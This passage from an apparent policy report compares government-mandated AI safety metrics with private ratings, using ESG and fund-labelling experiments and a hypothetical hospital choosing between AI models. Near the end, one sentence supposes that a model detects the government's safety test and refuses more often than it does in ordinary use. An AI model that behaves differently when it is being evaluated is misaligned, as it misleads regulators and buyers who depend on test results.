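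EU law gives official requirements a clearer advantage in claims against manufacturers. Its new product liability directive, 2024/2853, covers software and is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. A bad private rating does not create that presumption, though a claimant could still use it as evidence. A low score on a mandated metric would create it only if the law also set a minimum score.

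Insurers can attach a financial consequence to either kind of score. Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that excludes a risk might cover it for an extra premium if the customer meets a condition. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has linked insurance for AI agents to audits against its own private standard, AIUC-1. If our hospital could get cover only for a model that had passed such an audit, the private standard would in effect limit which models it could use, even though no government had mandated the standard.

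No reliable evidence yet shows which scores insurers would choose. Insurers have a stronger reason than most procurement officers to learn which score predicts harm, because they pay the claims. But they need a history of claims to learn from, and developers release new models so often that insurers have little time to build one.

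## What investors did when a mandated metric and a rating conflicted

Insurers have little history to learn from, but investors have faced a choice like the hospital's in experiments. In 2022, Nipper and colleagues claimed that green revenue outweighs a rating when the two disagree, but their full results don't support a claim that strong. Participants were as willing to invest when green revenue was good and the rating was bad as they were in the opposite case.

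### The green-revenue experiment

The researchers recruited 180 US residents through a paid online survey platform and asked them to act as private investors. The instructions described a fictional non-profit, the Sustainability Agency, which uses questionnaires about environmental impact to score companies that request it. Companies can choose whether to include the score in their annual reports. The instructions also described green revenue as a government-defined measure, but didn't mention the EU or any real rating agency, so opinions about either should have had little influence on the answers.

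Each participant judged 18 imaginary aluminium companies, one at a time and in random order. A company's financial performance was either high or low. Its agency score and its percentage of green revenue were each high, low or not reported. "High" meant above the industry average and "low" meant below it, and participants saw no actual figures. For each company, they moved a slider to show how likely they would be to invest, from 0 to 100 per cent.

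Before judging the companies, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who determines the agency score and how companies arrive at their green revenue. The researchers analysed only the 99 of 180 participants who answered both correctly and therefore knew that the official green revenue figure came from the company itself and the rating came from an outsider. The other 81 got at least one answer wrong despite having just read the same explanation, so a busy buyer might easily misunderstand where a score comes from too.

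The table shows the average probability of investing, in per cent, across companies with high and low financial performance.

| Agency rating | Little green revenue | Green revenue not reported | Much green revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27.4 | 30.8 | 45.6 |
| Not reported | 31.2 | 31.7 | 50.2 |
| High | 45.7 | 49.3 | 63.9 |

The paper's headline result compares a company that has a lot of green revenue and no rating (50.2) with one that has little green revenue and a high rating (45.7). The 4.5-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the official figure and the rating conflict only for the second company. The first has no rating, so its good official figure doesn't have to outweigh a bad one.

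### A tie in the conflict cases

The metric and the rating conflict in only two cells of the table. Participants gave an average probability of 45.6 per cent to a company with high green revenue and a low rating, and 45.7 per cent to one with low green revenue and a high rating.

This comparison places two of Nipper and colleagues' averages side by side. They do not draw it themselves, and they report no statistical test of the difference. But the tie holds at both levels of financial performance. Among companies that performed poorly, the averages were 22.4 per cent for the company with the good official figure and 22.1 per cent for the one with the good rating. Among companies that performed well, they were 68.7 and 69.2 per cent.

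A tie in a sample of 99 people could still hide a small lead for the metric or the rating. The standard error of the headline difference was 1.22 points. If the uncertainty about the tied pair is similar, the true gap could be up to about 2.4 points in either direction, so any lead is probably smaller than the headline difference.

Raising either the rating or green revenue from its lowest level to its highest also increased the probability of investing by about 18 percentage points, whether the other was low or high. Participants seem to have given the two measures equal weight and added them together.

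Participants gave a high rating about as much credit when the company had a lot of green revenue as when it had little. Nipper and colleagues had thought investors might give it less credit when green revenue was high, since the same clean operations would produce both the revenue and the rating. They suggest that people count favourable signals without checking whether they overlap. A hospital that did the same would overrate a model with two good scores from the same public benchmark.

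A high rating raised the probability of investing in a company with little green revenue from 27.4 to 45.7 per cent, so participants also did not treat a high official figure as a requirement. Financial performance mattered far more than either measure, adding about 50 percentage points. For our hospital, this suggests that when safety scores conflict, price or writing quality might often decide the purchase.

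Individual investors can have clear preferences even when the average scores are tied. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people score the company with the good official figure 2 points higher, and the other 40 score the company with the good rating 3 points higher. The averages are equal, but if each person had to choose one company, 60 would choose the one with the good official figure. The published averages don't show how many participants preferred each company.

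### How hiding a bad rating creates a lead

In the headline result, the metric outweighs the rating, but this depends on companies being able to hide bad ratings. A company with a lot of green revenue and a low rating can leave the rating out of its annual report, which raises the average probability of investing from 45.6 to 50.2 per cent. A company with little green revenue and a high rating can't leave out its green revenue if the law covers it, so it stays at 45.7 per cent. If the law didn't cover it, it could leave the figure out and reach 49.3 per cent.

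The next table rearranges the same averages according to which bad results a company may withhold.

| Which bad results companies can withhold | Good metric, bad rating | Bad metric, good rating | Lead for the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 45.7 | −0.1 |
| Ratings only | 50.2 | 45.7 | 4.5 |
| Both measures | 50.2 | 49.3 | 0.9 |

The metric clearly outweighs ratings only when companies must publish the metric but can withhold their ratings. Nipper and colleagues set out to study this situation, and they say they included low ratings only for completeness. Their headline therefore fairly describes a market in which companies can withhold their ratings.

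AI buyers are often in a different position, because the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI publish bad results whether or not the developer agrees. When buyers read these unsolicited ratings, the first row of the table is the better guide, and it shows no advantage for a mandated metric.

The second row may also overstate how much a company gains by withholding a bad rating. Participants were told that they could not infer from a missing rating that a company was hiding something. Real buyers who suspected that a developer had hidden a bad rating would give it less credit for its official score, as the unravelling argument predicts. Even with the instruction, participants treated a missing rating more like a bad one than a good one. For companies with little green revenue, the average was 31.2 per cent without a rating, 3.7 points higher than with a low rating and 14.5 points lower than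 with a high one.

### Who trusted the government's figure

After judging the companies, participants rated their agreement with six statements about government and markets, such as that regulation of business usually does more harm than good. The researchers split them at the median into 51 who were more favourable to government intervention and 48 who were less favourable.

Investors with more favourable attitudes to government were, on average, 21 percentage points more likely to invest when green revenue was high than when it was low. The difference was 16 points among investors with less favourable attitudes. The effect of the rating did not differ significantly between the two groups. Green revenue's lead over the rating was about 7 points in the first group and between 1 and 2 points in the second.

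In the conflict cases, according to averages calculated from the researchers' regression results, participants who favoured intervention gave 44.8 per cent to the company with the good official figure and 42.9 per cent to the one with the good rating. The less favourable group gave 46.4 and 48.6 per cent respectively. The overall tie may therefore combine a slight preference for the metric in the first group with a slight preference for the rating in the second. Both differences are only about 2 points, again with no published significance test, so chance could easily explain them. But they are a reason to doubt that every AI buyer would respond the same way. For example, a hospital whose managers distrust the government that designed the metric might not follow it.

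Nipper and colleagues changed their emphasis when they published the study in a journal in 2025. They dropped the abstract's claim that green revenue matters more when the measures disagree. The new abstract reports that green revenue influences investors and that ratings have an additional effect whether green revenue is high or low, so ratings "remain relevant for companies and investors". This fits the averages in the 2022 paper better than the original claim does.

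### A comparison that favours the rating

An official figure fared much worse in another experiment, which showed it beside a private rating. In *How do individuals perceive the EU taxonomy?*, Dumrose, Eckert and colleagues (2024) asked 411 German and 402 French individual investors to choose between bond funds. Each investor made six choices from sets of four funds, imagining an investment of €500.

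For each fund, the investors saw the percentage of its economic activities that complied with the EU taxonomy and a company's rating of its sustainability, from "very low" to "very high". The rating was real and came from the financial data firm Morningstar, though the researchers did not name the firm. Real taxonomy figures for the funds did not yet exist, so the researchers drew them at random within limits that depended on the rating. The investors also saw each fund's fees, recent returns and the share of its bonds that came from EU issuers.

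The researchers used the choices to estimate how much more investors would pay in fees for an improvement in each feature. In Germany, investors would accept fees 0.022 to 0.025 percentage points higher for one extra percentage point of taxonomy compliance, and 5.4 to 6.1 percentage points higher for a rating in the upper half of the scale rather than the lower half.

At those rates, a fund that complied fully with the taxonomy could charge a German investor only 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points more than one that did not comply at all. That is less than half the value of a good rating. In France, full compliance was worth about 2.0 percentage points and a good rating between 4.0 and 4.6. At the same fees and returns, the average investor would prefer a highly rated fund with no compliance to a poorly rated fund with high compliance.

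Dumrose and colleagues report these values separately and do not test one against the other. The calculations also assume that every percentage point of compliance is worth the same, so a rise from 90 to 100 per cent matters as much as one from 0 to 10. The presentation may also have helped the rating. "Very high" is easy to understand, whereas an investor who sees a compliance figure of 60 per cent has to work out whether that is good. The green-revenue experiment presented both measures simply as high or low, and the rating's advantage disappeared.

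If the government gives an AI model a safety score of 80 out of 100 and a private rater gives it an A, buyers may respond more strongly to the A. Adding whether the model is above or below average to the official score could remove that disadvantage.

In a separate survey of German adults in early 2021, the researchers found that only about 8 per cent had heard of the taxonomy, the official measure. After reading an explanation, 51 per cent agreed that meeting the taxonomy's goals made a sustainable investment more credible. Support was stronger among people who understood finance better and among those who already trusted financial firms, though people who distrusted the industry had the most need of a trustworthy source.

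### What professionals did with a bad official figure

An experiment suggests that a bad official figure affects professional investors more than a good one does. Chrzan and Pott (2024), in *The steering effect of the EU taxonomy*, analysed answers from 168 institutional investors and 152 retail investors in Germany. The institutional investors belonged to an online panel and worked for organisations such as banks, pension funds and insurers. The retail investors traded with their own money.

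All participants read about a fictional consumer-goods company with good finances. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the kind of environmental information that companies have long published without a common standard. Three more groups saw all of this plus the company's taxonomy figures, which were average for the industry in one group, above average in another and below average in the third.

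The institutional investors then recommended whether to sell, hold or buy the shares, on a five-point scale. Those who saw below-average taxonomy figures gave recommendations 0.51 points lower than those who saw above-average figures, a statistically significant difference. Their recommendations were also 0.46 points lower than those of investors who saw only the finances, though the evidence for that gap is weaker. Above-average figures raised recommendations by only 0.05 points compared with the finances alone.

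Retail investors scored the company's attractiveness from 0 to 10. The group that saw below-average taxonomy figures scored it 1.25 points higher than the group that saw only the finances. The group that saw above-average figures scored it 1.27 points higher, so whether the figures were above or below average made little difference. Investors who saw the conventional information without any taxonomy figures already scored the company about 1.2 points higher, so most of the increase probably came from that information.

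Chrzan and Pott conclude that unregulated information weakened the official signal for retail investors. A developer with a poor mandated score might exploit this effect by publishing the score within a long, reassuring safety report. Buyers without specialist staff could then think better of the model than if they had seen no safety information.

The study included no independent rating, so it can't show which of two conflicting scores a professional would follow. Its groups were also small, with 25 to 41 people each, and the researchers excluded many participants who failed to recognise what information they had seen. The result for institutional investors is still interesting because they resemble professional buyers more than the online participants in the green-revenue experiment do. If AI buyers behave like institutional investors, Model B's below-average score of 60 will hurt it more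 than Model A's above-average 80 will help Model A.

*Does the EU Taxonomy Regulation Nudge Investors?* examines mutual funds' actual holdings in the 600 European companies of the STOXX Europe 600 index during 2021 and 2022, the first two years of taxonomy reporting. It distinguishes green revenue, which the EU calls aligned, from eligible revenue, which comes from any activity on the EU's list, whether or not it meets the criteria. Making aluminium is on the list, for example, but a smelter's revenue is aligned only if the smelter is clean enough.

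Sustainable funds owned more of the companies with high shares of aligned activity, while conventional funds owned less of the companies with high eligible revenue. Sustainable funds also penalised companies that combined high eligible revenue with poor carbon performance, so they did not rely on the official figure alone when another measure contradicted it. This is the closest case in these data to a conflict between a mandated metric and a rating, although carbon performance is not a private rating.

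These patterns are correlations, and a sustainable fund might have bought a company's shares for reasons that also gave the company a high official figure. But they show that the same mandated number can attract some professionals and have no effect on others, or put them off. The researchers conclude that the disclosures deepened the division between sustainable and conventional funds instead of drawing more investors into sustainable finance. An AI safety metric might similarly have the most influence on buyers who already care about safety.

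### When two ratings disagree

A conflict can also make buyers less willing to choose any rated product. Janssen and Zhang (2025) tested this with 2,025 German retail investors in *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?* Participants divided €1,000 between a sustainable fund and a conventional one after seeing ratings of the sustainable fund from two large agencies, MSCI and LSEG. The researchers varied the average of the two ratings and how much they differed.

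Participants put about €8 more into the sustainable fund for each percentile its average rating rose, and about €1.10 less for each percentile the disagreement between the agencies grew. If a fund's ratings moved from 70 and 70 to 90 and 50, the average would stay the same but the gap would grow by 40 points. If that gap is the measure of disagreement, participants would put about €44 less into the fund, the same effect as a 5.5-percentile drop in its average rating.

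The average therefore had a much larger effect per point than the disagreement. Participants seem to have used the average and then made a modest deduction for uncertainty. They did not ignore conflicting ratings or adopt the worse one. Janssen and Zhang explain the deduction with a model in which disagreement makes investors less sure how sustainable a fund is, and some investors dislike that uncertainty.

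Disagreement had less effect on people who already held sustainable investments than on those who were less committed. People who knew more about finance and sustainability reacted more strongly to a good average and to disagreement. Professional AI buyers might therefore be more sensitive to a conflict than the typical participant, because they are more likely to notice it and understand what it implies.

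Both scores in this experiment were private, so it doesn't show whether people would deduct less if one score were official. But it raises the possibility that our hospital would buy neither Model A nor Model B. After seeing conflicting scores for both models, the hospital might decide that nobody really knows which is safe and let its doctors keep writing their own discharge notes. In that case, a mandate could reduce purchases by adding another score that disagrees with the others.

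Investors outside the experiment may never see the conflict. About 45 per cent of the participants had not heard of ESG ratings, and another 31 per cent had heard of them but did not know what they meant. Only 6 per cent actively used them in their own investment decisions. This experiment and the green-revenue experiment both showed participants the scores, so they measure how scores influence buyers who have seen them.

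### Official labels and claims that investors distrust

An official measure can have more influence when buyers have no other reason to believe a seller's claims. Kohl (2026), in *The Role of ESG Narratives and Mandatory ESG Fund Disclosure*, studied labels that an EU law has required for investment funds since March 2021. Article 9 ("dark green") funds have an explicit sustainable objective. Article 8 ("light green") funds promote environmental or social characteristics but need not have such an objective. Article 6 covers all other funds.

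Kohl recruited experienced German investors through a shareholders' association and a financial magazine. Each investor compared a conventional fund with two environmental funds and stated the highest extra annual fee they would pay for their preferred fund on a €1,000 investment. Five randomly chosen participants received a real investment based on their answers, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

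In one version, the first environmental fund presented sustainability as a way to earn higher returns, while the second pursued an environmental goal alongside a moderate return. Investors who saw these descriptions were 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the second fund to the conventional one than investors who did not. They expected it to earn less but did not believe it would do more good.

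The same investors then chose again after the official labels were added, Article 8 for the first fund and Article 9 for the second. They became about 6 percentage points more likely to prefer the second fund to the conventional one, and were willing to pay about €1.20 more a year for it. The labels reversed roughly a third of the earlier fall in demand. Investors now expected the Article 9 fund to have more impact, while their expectations of the other fund's impact hardly changed.

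The labels had no significant effect when investors saw no descriptions of the funds' aims, or when both funds described the same aim. Kohl takes this as evidence that investors were not simply attracted to a green logo. The labels helped when they supported a specific claim that people would otherwise have doubted. An AI metric could similarly help a developer that says it has sacrificed some performance for safety, since buyers can't easily check that claim.

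Investors also moved money in the real market. Before the law, funds with a stated environmental goal ranked 7 to 11 percentiles lower for new investment than funds that presented sustainability as a way to increase returns. Afterwards, this difference essentially disappeared. The law relied heavily on fund managers to classify their own funds, and regulators tightened the requirements in 2022, around the time of several prominent greenwashing cases. Kohl therefore attributes the change to disclosure combined with enforcement. Investors might similarly place little trust in a metric that AI developers calculate themselves until a regulator has punished someone for a false score.

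Some participants still distrusted the labels because of the earlier enforcement problems. The labels may not last. Climate & Company (2026) describes new categories for sustainable funds, which would require at least 70 per cent of a portfolio to follow the relevant strategy and exclude certain investments. Investors who had learned what "Article 9" meant would have to learn the new categories, just as AI buyers would have to relearn a safety metric after any substantial revision.

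Kohl compared the official labels with funds' own marketing, which is a weaker competitor than an independent rating. The experiment shows that a mandate can make a doubtful claim more believable, but a respected private rater might have had at least as large an effect.

### From online investors to professional buyers

In *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025) tested whether investors overstate what they would pay for sustainability when no real money is involved. They randomly assigned more than 2,100 investors from Germany and France to hypothetical choices or to choices with real incentives. Stated willingness to pay was not significantly higher when the choices were hypothetical. The 99 participants in the green-revenue experiment had nothing at stake, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss its results.

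Other differences are harder to dismiss. The participants rated each company separately, whereas a hospital has to choose one model over the other. They spent an average of less than twelve minutes on the whole survey and never had to defend a decision to a finance director or a patient's lawyer. They also had no purchasing rules for how much weight to give each measure.

Participants in the green-revenue experiment also knew only whether a company was above or below average, so they could not give more weight to a large lead than to a small one. Participants who counted good and bad results would consider Models A and B equal, but a buyer who looked at the actual scores could reasonably prefer Model B, because its lead on the private rating is much larger than Model A's lead on the mandated metric.

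The experiments are more useful for testing the claim that a score will prevail simply because a government mandates it than for predicting what hospitals will do. Results from 99 online investors are not a sound basis for predicting that hospitals will split evenly between the official score and the private one. In the green-revenue experiment, every participant whose answers counted had shown that they knew about the government's role, which favoured the official figure, but they also knew that companies calculated the figure themselves, which worked against it. A score from a public laboratory might do better against an independent rating.

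The institutional investors' behaviour is probably the best available guide to how a professional would first react to an official figure. They marked a company down for a bad official figure and gave it almost no credit for a good one. A purchasing manager who reacted the same way would start with doubts about Model B because of its official figure of 60. Chrzan and Pott did not test whether a private rating of 90 would remove a professional's doubts.

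## Why two safety scores for the same system disagree

A hospital purchasing manager may see an official score of 60 and a private rating of 90 for the same system. Whether the private rating should remove the manager's doubts depends on why the scores differ. If the private rater examined risks that the government left out, both scores may be right. If both tested the same thing and got different results, the hospital needs to find out which result applies to it. If they agree on every result but weigh the results differently, the hospital has to decide which ones matter for its own use. A buyer who sees only the two totals can't tell these situations apart.

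### How much ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. It measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two raters' scores move together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The correlation for credit ratings was about 0.99, although calculating it required converting letter grades into numbers.

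These correlations can be used to estimate roughly how often two ratings might conflict. If two raters' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.54, the raters will rank two randomly chosen companies in opposite order about 32 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, they will do so less than 5 per cent of the time. If a mandated AI metric and a private rating agreed only as well as typical ESG ratings do, a hospital comparing two randomly chosen models would face a conflict nearly a third of the time. Conflicts would be more frequent if the models on its shortlist had similar scores, because a small difference is easier to reverse.

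Credit raters have an easier job, because creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning (the probability of default) and companies have had a century to standardise their accounts. ESG performance and AI safety both depend partly on values. But ESG raters also disagree about plain facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs the board, yet the raters' scores for this had a correlation of only 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

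### Scope, measurement and weight

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon divide disagreement between raters into scope, measurement and weight. Raters differ in scope when they assess different things, as when only one considers lobbying. They differ in measurement when they use different indicators for the same thing. For example, one may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. They differ in weight when they disagree about how important an issue is.

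To separate these causes, the researchers collected all 709 indicators behind the six ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. They created a category whenever at least two raters had indicators for the same attribute, and gave each unmatched indicator its own category. Only ten categories appeared in all six ratings, and only three raters looked at taxes.

The researchers then averaged each rater's indicators within a category and estimated the weights that best reproduced the rater's overall scores. This simple model explained 79 to 99 per cent of the variation in the original ratings. For each pair of raters, they calculated the effect of scope from the categories that only one rater covered. They calculated the effect of measurement by applying the same weights to both raters' scores in the categories that both covered, so that only the scores could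 differ. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to differences in weight.

On average, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence between ESG ratings, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent. Raters would therefore still disagree almost as much if they agreed on how important each issue is.

The shares vary widely between pairs of raters. KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably use similar data, differed mainly in scope (81 per cent). Moody's and Refinitiv differed mainly in measurement (79 per cent). In an earlier draft, described in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*, measurement accounted for 50.1 per cent of the disagreement among five raters, scope for 36.7 per cent and weight for 13.2 per cent. The final version used a different statistical method, which made scope as important as measurement. Weight was the smallest cause in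 each of these analyses.

How much of the disagreement is attributed to scope rather than measurement also depends on how broad the categories are. When the researchers used a standard list of 26 broader categories, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60 per cent. If they had counted only identical indicators as shared, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. Similarly, if one AI rater tests whether a model refuses blunt harmful requests and another tests disguised ones, they differ in measurement if all refusals form one category, but in scope if blunt and disguised requests are separate categories.

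Raters can also disagree because they compare the same company with different peers. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, estimate that differences in how raters classify industries and choose peer groups explain 30 per cent of industry-level differences in ESG scores. An AI model that refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests might look good beside other open-weight models and poor beside the leading proprietary ones. Two raters could then give it opposite grades even if they ran the same test and got the same result.

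### A worked example for AI

The same approach can explain a conflict over a single AI model. A hypothetical Model C scores 85 on the mandated metric and 62 with a private rater. If the average model scores 70 on both, Model C is well above average on the mandated metric and below average on the private rating.

The official score averages how well the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists hijacking by instructions hidden in a document. The private rater tests both and also assesses the model's conduct as an agent and the developer's governance.

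| Component | Official result | Official weight | Private result | Private weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 90 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.4 |
| Resisting hijacking | 80 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Conduct as an agent | Not tested | – | 40 | 0.2 |
| Company governance | Not tested | – | 50 | 0.2 |
| Total | 85 | | 62 | |

The hospital can explain the 23-point gap by converting the official score into the private score one step at a time. Replacing the official refusal result of 90 with the private rater's 70 lowers the average from 85 to 75, so measurement accounts for −10 points. Adding the results for agent conduct and governance, with all four results weighted equally, lowers the average to 60, so scope accounts for −15. Applying the private rater's weights raises the total to 62, so weighting accounts for +2.

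This split depends on the order of the changes, as the next table shows.

| Order of changes | Measurement | Scope | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement, scope, weight | −10 | −15 | +2 | −23 |
| Scope, measurement, weight | −5 | −20 | +2 | −23 |
| Scope, weight, measurement | −8 | −20 | +5 | −23 |

The refusal results differ by 20 points in every row. That difference moves the total by 10 points when refusal is half the score, by 5 when it is a quarter, and by 8 under the private rater's weights. The hospital should therefore pay more attention to the component results than to the exact share of each cause. The ESG percentages come from one fixed procedure applied to hundreds of companies, so they aren't comparable with the split for a single model.

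ESG ratings may be a poor guide to AI ratings in general. Today's AI raters examine very different things, from how a company treats whistleblowers to how much it costs to jailbreak a model. These differences in scope probably explain more of the disagreement among AI raters than among ESG raters.

### What a buyer should do about each cause

The part of the gap that comes from scope may not be a contradiction. The government didn't test Model C as an agent, so the private rater's score of 40 doesn't conflict with any official finding. The hospital can reasonably give that score little weight if the model will only draft notes for a doctor to check, but it may be the most important number in the table if the model will also file the notes and book follow-up appointments by itself. Similarly, the developer's governance might matter little for a one-year contract but much more if the hospital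 expects to depend on the company for a decade.

The refusal results of 90 and 70 do conflict. The hospital should first check whether the government and the rater tested the same version of Model C with the same filters. If they did, it needs a new test, which can be small. Suppose both results are percentages and the hospital's staff write 100 harmful requests of the kind that worry them. If the model's true refusal rate for such requests is 90 per cent, about 95 in 100 tests of this size will give a result between 84 and 96 per cent. If the true rate is 70 per cent, the range is 61 to 79. These ranges don't overlap, so one test would usually show which figure is closer to the truth for this hospital. A smaller disagreement would need a much larger test, with about 660 requests to separate 90 from 85 per cent as clearly.

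A new test might also show that both results are right. If Model C refused 90 per cent of blunt requests and 70 per cent of disguised ones, the government and the rater would have tested different things under the same name.

The hospital could save money by averaging the two refusal results, which would give it 80. That makes sense if raters' errors are random, but Berg and colleagues found that ESG raters' disagreements follow a pattern. A company that gets a good score from a rater in one category tends to get good scores from the same rater in others. They call this the rater effect, also known as the halo effect. Differences between companies explained 22 per cent of the variation in category scores. Also allowing each rater a general opinion of each company raised this to 38 per cent. The rater effect therefore accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation, or 15 per cent after allowing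 for differences between categories.

The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggest that analysts may specialise in companies instead of issues, so that a good impression of a company affects every score it receives. Another possible cause, S&P Global told them, is that some raters will not give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the corresponding question unanswered, however well it performs.

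AI ratings that rely on human judges could have the same problem. An expert grading for the Future of Life Institute who was impressed by a company in the first five domains might be generous in the sixth. Automated tests aren't subject to this bias, but running them all without the developer's filters could lower several of a model's scores at once. If the private rater tested Model C this way, the model's 70 for refusal and 40 for agent conduct might partly have the same cause, and the hospital should not count them as two separate warnings.

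More testing can't resolve a disagreement about weights, because the right weights depend on what the buyer needs. The hospital can apply its own weights to the results it accepts. Suppose it accepts all four of the private rater's results but worries most about hijacking, because the model will read letters from outside. If it gives hijacking a weight of 0.5, refusal 0.3 and the other two 0.1 each, Model C scores 70 instead of 62. The hospital would have to recalculate its other candidates' scores the same way before comparing them with Model C's.

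Explaining why two scores disagree requires the results behind the totals. Berg and colleagues had to ask each ESG rater for its underlying indicators. They suggest that regulators require raters to map their data to a common list of categories, which would make disagreements easier to trace while leaving raters free to use their own methods. An AI law could require the same of private raters, and could require the government to publish the components of its own metric.

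### Whether a mandate would reduce disagreement

Requiring every developer to publish the same information may not make private raters agree more. Research on ESG disclosure only partly supports the idea that it would, and one prominent study found the opposite.

In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019; journal version 2022) studied 5,637 companies from 69 countries between 2004 and 2016. They used ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics on a scale of 0 to 100. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings for the same year, which averaged 12.3 points. When a company's disclosure increased by one standard deviation, or 15 points on a 100-point scale, disagreement about it tended to rise by about 1.4 points.

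One explanation is that raters treat missing information in similar ways. If a company leaves out something important that its competitors report, raters tend to assume the worst. If hardly anyone in the industry reports it, they tend to assume that the company is average. Once the company publishes a figure, each rater has to decide whether it is good, and raters may look at different figures. For example, the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages under new reporting guidelines. Thomson Reuters then raised the company's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

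The researchers also found that when countries or stock exchanges made ESG disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies rose compared with companies not yet subject to such rules. They advise caution about this result because much of the data comes from a few countries and some of the mandates seem to have had little effect on disclosure.

Greater disagreement after a mandate is not necessarily a bad sign, because raters may start to disagree once they have evidence to interpret. Raters who know nothing about a company can agree because they guess in the same way. If developers published nothing about how their models behave as agents, for example, private raters might all give every developer the same cautious grade, and a hospital could mistake that for a well-founded consensus.

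In their summary of the research, Christensen and colleagues report that raters disagree less about a company's efforts, such as whether it has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the percentage of women it employs. AI raters could similarly agree that a developer has published a safety framework and still disagree about whether refusing 12 per cent of harmless requests is acceptable. A mandated metric would usually measure outcomes, because buyers want to know how a model behaves. The law might therefore need to provide both the result and benchmarks for interpreting it.

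Other researchers have linked disclosure to less disagreement. Michael Kimbrough and three co-authors report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (2022) that raters disagreed less about US companies that voluntarily issued ESG reports. Disagreement was lower for longer reports but higher for more positive ones. The link between reporting and agreement was stronger when an outsider, especially an accounting firm, had checked the report.

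However, companies chose whether to issue these reports, so those that did may have been easier to rate for other reasons. Levels warns that most research on ESG disclosure covers voluntary reporting, where stronger performers are more likely to report, and may not apply when reporting is mandatory. Christensen and colleagues' findings are closer to the case of a mandate, but they concern broad disclosure requirements, which leave raters much to interpret.

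A mandated AI metric would make developers report the same thing, which is different from making them report more. Cheng, Lou and Yang (2023), in *ESG Reporting Divergence*, studied this distinction using data on US companies from 2006 to 2020. They checked which of 122 items each company reported. They then measured the similarity of each pair of companies in an industry by dividing the number of items both reported by the number at least one reported. If one company reports 60 items, another reports 50 and they have 40 in common, they report 70 different items between them, so their similarity is 40/70, or 0.57.

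Among companies that disclosed the same amount, raters disagreed more about those that disclosed different items from their competitors. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's difference from its competitors was associated with a small rise in disagreement, of 4.5 per cent of a standard deviation. The same increase was associated with a 24 per cent fall in how well ratings predicted the company's later ESG performance, as measured by news reports. Consistent reporting may therefore improve the accuracy of ratings more than it improves agreement among raters.

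Cheng and colleagues also studied US industries in which many companies had subsidiaries in the EU. After the EU introduced its reporting rules, these industries' environmental reporting became more uniform than that of other industries, and raters disagreed less about their environmental performance. This is the most encouraging evidence for a mandate, although it comes from a side effect of the EU law on US companies. The study recorded only whether companies reported an item, not how they measured it. A mandated AI metric would also standardise the measurement, so it might reduce disagreement more.

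Common standards don't always reduce disagreement. Arena, Azzone and colleagues (2025) studied large European and US companies in *ESG Rating Disagreement and Sustainability Reporting* and found that adopting reporting standards did not change disagreement among raters, but having an outsider check the report reduced it. Kimbrough and co-authors also found a benefit from outside checks. These findings are a reason for a government to have someone verify developers' scores. *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, a review of 51 papers by Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues, concludes that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on the kind of disclosure and the institutions around it.

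Rules for raters may be among those institutions. The asset manager Mirova summarises a comparison of five countries in which raters disagreed least in Japan, which has a non-binding code of conduct for them. Germany was among the countries with high disagreement, even though disclosure is compulsory there. The five countries differ in too many other ways to show that the code reduced disagreement, but the result fits the finding that much disagreement comes from how raters measure things.

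The likely effect of a mandate on Model C's scores depends on what the law requires. Private raters might well disagree more if developers had to publish thousands of pages of test transcripts, because there would be more to interpret. If the law instead required an independently checked refusal rate on a common set of requests, raters might adopt it. Using a refusal result of 90 instead of 70 would raise the private rater's total for Model C from 62 to 70 and shrink the gap between the two scores from 23 points to 15. The remaining gap would come from differences in scope and weight, which a common refusal test can't change.

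Closer agreement would help the hospital only if the official result were right. If Model C had detected the government's test and refused more often than it does in ordinary use, the private rater's 70 would be the hospital's only warning about refusal. The hospital would lose that warning when the rater adopted the official figure.

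## Markets that have both official and private safety or quality ratings

American car buyers can compare models by the government's star ratings or by a private safety award, and American patients can look up official and private ratings of the same hospital. Studies of these markets find that both kinds of score change what people choose. But none of the studies isolates cases where an official and a private score disagree, so they are better evidence of when people respond to a score than of which one they follow when the two conflict.

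### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US federal agency, rates the safety of new cars from one to five stars. NHTSA presents the stars as a guide to protection beyond the legal safety standards that every car on sale must meet. Carmakers must print the stars on a new car's window sticker, so they can't hide a bad result. This makes the stars the car market's nearest equivalent to a mandated metric, although NHTSA tests only some models (37 for the 2025 model year).

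The main private rater is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that insurance associations founded in 1959. It publishes poor results as well as good ones and gives the best performers its Top Safety Pick award.

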